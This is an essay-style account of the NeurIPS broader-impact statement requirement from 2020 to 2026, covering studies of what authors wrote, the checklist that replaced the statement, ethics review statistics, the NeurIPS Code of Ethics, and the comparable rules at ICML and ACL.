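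Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) concentrated on harms in their statement for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, and tested some of them. They monitored forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud. They had seen considerable talk of misuse there after GPT-2's release, but since then had found fewer experiments and no successful use. They also consulted professional threat analysts about state-backed groups, and judged that the danger from less skilled groups was not immediate but could grow as models became more reliable.

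"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, tested the model for gender, racial and religious bias, and discussed the energy needed to train and run it. The gender test gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and measured which words it was likely to produce next. For 83% of the occupations, a male word was more likely than a female one. Adding "competent" before the occupation strengthened the male lean.

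All four peer reviewers of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) praised its broader-impact section in reports that NeurIPS posted. One wrote that the section could have been a great paper in itself. Another liked the analysis of bias but said they were not an expert on the subject, so a lack of expertise affected reviewers as well as authors. A third wanted more of the discussion in the main body, where it would have had to share eight pages with the experiments.

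The statement shows what authors could do with unlimited space, but few had OpenAI's resources, and a graduate student with a deadline had no comparable team. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* credits Ariel Herbert-Voss with the threat analysis, Sandhini Agarwal with the fairness tests, and Jack Clark with leading the work on ethical impacts. OpenAI had also been discussing the misuse of its language models since 2019, a year before the rule, and might well have done much of this work without it.

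### The predictions and the evidence

Ashurst and colleagues found some support for reflection and coordination, two of the four benefits that Prunkl and colleagues had predicted. The statements show publicly which harms the field recognizes, and this could help with coordination. None of the four studies shows that an author spotted a danger earlier than others would have, or that anyone changed a project or a policy because of a statement.

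The 90% who did not opt out may not have reflected much on their work's impact. When they republished the study in 2022, Ashurst and colleagues wrote that statement lengths "do not reveal anything about content or quality". An author can think hard about a theorem, decide that it has no foreseeable effect and write two words, while someone else fills a page with familiar warnings. Opting out means declining to discuss the question publicly, which authors may do even after thinking about it. To learn whether they thought about it, someone has to ask them, and so far only the small survey had done that.

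Of the predicted harms, poor quality has the most evidence. Authors spent little time on their statements, and some left out negative effects, which the rule explicitly asked for. Ashurst and colleagues suggested that the many very short statements might also be a sign that authors were trivializing ethics. This is possible, but the example NeurIPS gave authors contained a statement of only 191 words, about as long as the average statement they wrote.

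There is less evidence on the other fears. The survey's angrier comments show that some researchers resented the task, but not how many. Prunkl and colleagues had worried that the field might polarize along institutional lines, but academics and company researchers in the survey were divided in similar ways over the framing. Nobody tested whether a reassuring statement gave readers a false sense of security.

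Prunkl and colleagues suggested that authors may have played down harms because their employers feared legal liability, or because of motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusion one would like to be true. Commercial pressure could also have affected many papers, since about 39% had at least one author with a company affiliation and over 16% had one from Google's parent, Alphabet. However, papers written entirely by company researchers opted out slightly less often than purely academic ones (7% against 11%), and the longest discussion of harms came from a company. Neither fact rules out commercial pressure, since a company's researchers could write at length and still leave out whatever threatened its business.

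Confusion with funders' requirements may be a simpler explanation for some of the tilt. Other authors thought the rule was about immediate effects, in one case those within the next six months. Clearer instructions could correct these mistakes, but would do less to reduce the influence of an employer's interests.

The first year was a weak test of what such a requirement could achieve, because authors had few examples, no stated purpose and little reason to believe that anyone would read their statements. The studies of the final statements also cover only accepted papers, and there were no earlier statements to compare them with.

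Authors might have written better statements with practice and better guidance. One respondent to Abuhamad and Rheault instead expected the statements to become a formality once people could look up previous years' papers for "inspiration". NeurIPS dropped the separate mandatory statement in 2021, so neither prediction could be tested under the same rule.

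## How NeurIPS changed the rule from 2021 onward

NeurIPS required a separate impact statement for only one year. In March 2021 the new program chairs replaced it with a checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues wrote in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that they had read authors' feedback on the 2020 conference, listened to the workshop discussions, looked at similar efforts elsewhere and consulted researchers inside and outside NeurIPS. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how to write about it.

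Nearly everyone in the survey presented at the workshop wanted examples of impact statements, which is consistent with the wish for guidance. The wish for flexibility is harder to check, because the chairs gave no figures from their own survey. Ashurst and colleagues thought hostility to the requirement might have contributed to the change.

The chairs created the checklist by adding questions on limitations, research ethics and effects on society to the reproducibility checklist NeurIPS had used since 2019. Authors answered yes, no or "n/a" and could point to the relevant part of the paper. The chairs put the questions in the paper template, hoping authors would notice them while still writing.

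The impact question was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" A yes was generally better, but the chairs accepted that some authors would answer no and did not treat that as grounds for rejection. They also promised to tell reviewers to reward authors who were open about harms. By 2026 NeurIPS had changed some of these details again:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
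| Place | Separate section | Authors' choice | Authors' choice |
| Page limit | Outside the 8 pages | Inside the 9 pages | Inside the 9 pages |
| Impacts | Positive and negative | Negative | Positive and negative |
| Form | Free text | Question; "no" acceptable | Question; "no" acceptable with a justification |
| In the published paper | Statement | Checklist optional | Checklist compulsory |

The chairs added the ninth page partly to make room for discussing broader impacts, but authors could use it for anything. Ashurst and colleagues objected that a discussion of harm now had to compete for space with other material, such as another experiment. They also expected these discussions to be harder to track, since they could appear anywhere in a paper.

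They acknowledged the counterargument that thinking about society should be part of the research, and that a section after the main text separates the two. Prunkl and colleagues had made a similar point about a British research funder, which dropped its separate impact section because it wanted applicants to build impact into their projects. This is a good argument for moving the discussion into the paper, but the move only helps if authors still write the discussion.

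### What authors wrote when they had a choice

Most 2021 papers did not include an impact statement. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched the papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a statement in 768, or 32.9%. Under the compulsory rule in 2020, about 90% of papers had contained something more than an opt-out. The group was based mainly at Northeastern and Northwestern universities and included the three researchers who had earlier read 300 of the 2020 statements.

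A search for set phrases can miss papers that discuss impact in other words. To check for this, Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the 1,566 papers that their program had not flagged, and found that none discussed impact. The sample is small enough that the program could still have missed a statement in about one in five of those papers, but even then fewer than half of all papers would have had one.

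Among papers that still included a statement in the main text, the median length was 113 words, slightly below the 2020 figure. Liu and colleagues read 231 of the statements, chosen at random. Many discussed benefits even though the rule now concerned harms, and 14% warned about malicious users, often with the same few examples, such as deepfakes and surveillance. Only 26 proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in five the authors had already put one into practice.

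Authors often left the problem to practitioners, future researchers or their subfield as a whole. One team working on methods that sort data into groups wrote that such methods have problems with fairness and privacy, but that it did not expect its own paper to add any. This resembles the Partnership on AI's advice to write only about what one's own advance adds. Under that advice, a team that thinks its advance adds no risk has nothing to write.

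These authors had a point, however. In the abstract for *How Should a Machine Learning Researcher Think About AI Ethics?*, a 2021 NeurIPS panel that Raji moderated, the organizers noted that real-world impact often comes from the combined progress of many papers and is difficult to attribute to any one. Liu and colleagues accepted that authors can't foresee everything but worried about the habit of calling a method neutral. An author who keeps writing that the consequences are beyond their control may come to believe it more firmly.

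### Published criteria and a larger ethics review

NeurIPS published criteria for its ethics review before the next submission deadline, which partly answered Lance Fortnow's complaint that the criteria were unknown. Eight people, including Raji, Iason Gabriel, Kate Crawford and two legal scholars, wrote about the criteria in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021). They started from a document that NeurIPS gave its ethics reviewers in 2020, and they cited the workshop and later requests for more structure.

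One part of the guidelines covered harm to society, for example whether a method directly facilitates injury or could seriously damage the environment. The other covered how researchers do their work, including whether their data identifies anyone or contains bias. Authors could therefore address a badly collected dataset separately from a dangerous application, whereas many had conflated the two in 2020.

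Raji and the computer scientist Samy Bengio chaired the 2021 ethics review, which had 105 reviewers, up from 22 the year before. The chairs now assigned two ethics reviewers to every flagged paper, even those unlikely to be accepted, because they wanted authors to learn from the process. Ethics reviewers could not reject papers themselves, but the program chairs could in extreme cases. The 2020 chairs had already used this power four times, although Liu and colleagues describe it as new in 2021.

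Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The chairs conditionally accepted eight and eventually gave all eight final acceptance. They rejected another because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due.

Bengio and colleagues reported in their retrospective that the ethics reviewers' expertise did not match the problems very well. Ninety-two reviewers knew about discrimination and bias, which came up in 34 of the flagged papers. Only 13 had legal expertise, although 28 papers raised legal questions.

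The ethics reviewers also disagreed with one another. Among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw a problem in 39%, neither did in about 35%, and they split on the remaining 26%. They therefore agreed about three-quarters of the time, compared with about half if they had guessed at the same overall rates. That is moderate agreement, and not obviously worse than the record of IRBs.

Choosing which papers to send them was a bigger problem. In an experiment that year, two independent committees reviewed each of 882 papers. Reviewers on the first committees flagged 23 papers and those on the second flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If they had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been

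23 × 22 / 882 ≈ 0.6 papers.

Two committees flagging papers at random would agree on three or more only about one time in fifty, so the reviewers were probably responding to something real in the papers. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other had only about a 13% chance of flagging it too, so whether a paper got an ethics review depended heavily on who reviewed it.

Some of this inconsistency was harmless, because not every flag was justified. Some reviewers flagged papers because the results were badly presented, and others reported plagiarism, which the form had listed by mistake. Together, the two committees flagged 42 different papers. If a third of those flags were unjustified, which is roughly in line with the ethics reviewers' verdicts, that would leave 28 papers with a real problem, at most three of which both committees had flagged.

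Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers that reviewers had missed. Some were about generating faces and voices, and others used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons.

The checklist also helped the ethics reviewers less than the chairs had hoped. Reviewers could not tell from its pointers alone whether authors had thought about a problem, so they often had to read the whole paper in a short time. Bengio and colleagues, who were running the new system, conceded that separate sections on impact and limitations make this assessment easier, which supports Ashurst and colleagues' objection.

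### What the ethics reviewers asked for

Liu and colleagues also read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers. In two-thirds of the reviews, reviewers asked the authors to add something, often a fuller discussion, and in only six they asked them to remove something. In about half, they recommended that authors identify or discuss a problem, and in just over a quarter, they recommended steps to reduce it.

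A few requests affected the research itself. One reviewer asked a team to stop using 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset its creators had retracted. The team agreed and explained that it had used the dataset because an earlier paper had. Another reviewer asked a different team to remove or replace experiments that predicted whether a face was attractive.

Authors who replied were always willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions that called for a change. But authors responded to only 31% of the ethics reviews that year, and nobody checked whether they made the promised changes unless acceptance depended on them. The sample also leaves out 215 rejected papers whose ethics reviews are private, and those may have included the worst cases.

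### The Code of Ethics and the falling flag rate

Unclear flags were still a problem in 2022. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) reported in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 419 main-track papers, 115 of them without choosing a category of concern. The ethics chairs had to check those 115 by hand and found no apparent problem in 103. People involved in the review were also still asking whether ethical issues alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper, two years after NeurIPS first rejected papers on ethical grounds.

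A larger share of papers in the separate datasets and benchmarks track raised ethical concerns. Reviewers flagged 81 papers, and the ethics chairs confirmed problems in 31. In four of these, they considered the problems serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. Many of the concerns were about consent and privacy, but the chairs decided not to require IRB approval because researchers in some countries have little access to IRBs.

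In April 2023 NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics, after publishing a provisional draft the year before. Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, who chaired the committee, described the code in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* as an initial version that would change with the technology. The contributors included Gabriel and Shakir Mohamed, whom the workshop had listed as panelists.

The code has firmer rules than the 2021 checklist. Researchers must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage and, in most cases, avoid datasets whose creators have withdrawn them. NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Surveillance should not be used to predict someone's race or sexuality. NeurIPS only asks authors to consider some other risks, such as environmental damage. It can revoke a paper's publication if its authors violated the code.

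In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (NeurIPS, 2023), that year's ethics chairs reported that reviewers had flagged 502 papers, or 3.77% of submissions, down from 4.37% in 2022. They saw the drop as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously.

The figures don't support that well. Most of the fall came from the datasets track, where the rate dropped from 25% to 11%. In the main track it fell only from 3.5% to 3.2%, and the form had changed to require reviewers in 2023 to name a specific area of concern. In 2022 they had flagged 80 main-track papers without naming one. Without those 80, the 2022 rate would have been 2.7%, so flags with a stated reason may have become more common. Flags for discrimination and bias rose from 47 to 122. Since committees' flags had overlapped so little in 2021, a small change in the rate may reflect how reviewers use the form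 more than what authors submit.

### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS has more than doubled in size since the first impact statements. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 main-track submissions and acknowledges that the chairs had to rely on more first-time area chairs. If reviewers flagged papers at the 2023 rate, there would be about 690 ethics cases a year. With two reviews per paper and five papers per reviewer, NeurIPS would need at least 276 ethics reviewers.

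The rule on where to discuss impacts has hardly changed. In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2025) did not require a "broader impacts" section but still told authors to consider negative impacts. They could discuss these anywhere, including the supplementary material, as long as the discussion stayed within the page limit. This is confusing, because supplementary material doesn't count towards the limit. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) repeats the instruction.

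The checklist has become stricter and clearer. In its 2026 paper template, NeurIPS (2026) warns that it will reject without review any submission that lacks a checklist. Authors must justify every answer in a sentence or two, and the final checklist appears with the published paper. Of the 16 questions, the tenth asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts, and the eleventh asks about safeguards for releasing models or data that people could easily misuse.

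The guidance also covers general-purpose methods, which the 2020 rules had handled badly. Under the guidance, authors should point out a harmful use if their work leads directly to it. Someone who improves image generators might mention deepfakes, but someone who invents a general way to train neural networks faster need not. Authors should also consider the harms that could arise when a system works as intended, when it gives wrong results and when somebody misuses it. This is much more help than authors had in 2020, although it still requires little discussion of harms from the most widely useful methods.

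*Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper posted in November with the NeurIPS checklist attached, contains a typical example of the "no" that the checklist permits. The answer states that the paper briefly mentions one benefit, less "p-hacking" (trying analyses until one gives a significant result), and does not address any negative impacts. It gives no reason, although the guidance asks for one. The checklist does at least let readers see the omission without searching the paper.

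Reviewers can still act on an important omission. The 2026 handbook's examples of clear ethical concerns include a paper that fails to discuss the "dual-use implications" of its method, meaning its potential for harmful as well as beneficial use. Such a paper may need revision or be rejected. On this point, NeurIPS has moved away from its 2020 rule and closer to the 2018 proposal. A "no" on the checklist is generally not grounds for rejection, so the handbook leaves reviewers to decide when an omission is serious enough to act on.

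NeurIPS recruited ethics reviewers again in 2024, under Chen and Lakkaraju (2024), and in 2026. In its latest call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) describes rejection as a rare response to gross violations and says it has invited authors in past cases to revise and resubmit. It also now requires every dataset submission to include standardized information about responsible use, according to its May newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026).

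### Other conferences

ACL Rolling Review, a shared peer-review system for research on language processing, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of NeurIPS's closest counterparts, instead introduced a rule very like the 2020 NeurIPS one. By early 2024 it required a separate impact statement at the end of each paper, outside the page limit.

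ICML also gave authors with little to add a ready-made statement, which says that the work has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here." The conference warned authors to think before using it, because ethics reviewers would see the statement if someone later flagged the paper. NeurIPS had not spelled out this reason for care in 2020, though it applies only to authors who expect their paper to be flagged.

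Jessica Hullman, who had worked with Nanayakkara on both studies of NeurIPS statements, made fun of the ICML text in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024). She proposed that authors discuss impacts alongside related work and cite existing critical research. Authors already know how to do this, and they expect reviewers to object if they miss an important source. They would also rely less on their own expertise.

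A commenter replied that authors would copy citations from one another, including citations to bad papers, and asked for evidence that impact statements had achieved anything. The commenter suggested letting a random half of NeurIPS papers omit the statement and comparing the effects a year later. Those effects would be hard to measure, and a year is probably too short. A trial could more easily test whether writing a statement changes what researchers work on next. NeurIPS already runs randomized experiments on its review process, but none of the studies of its impact statements has used one.
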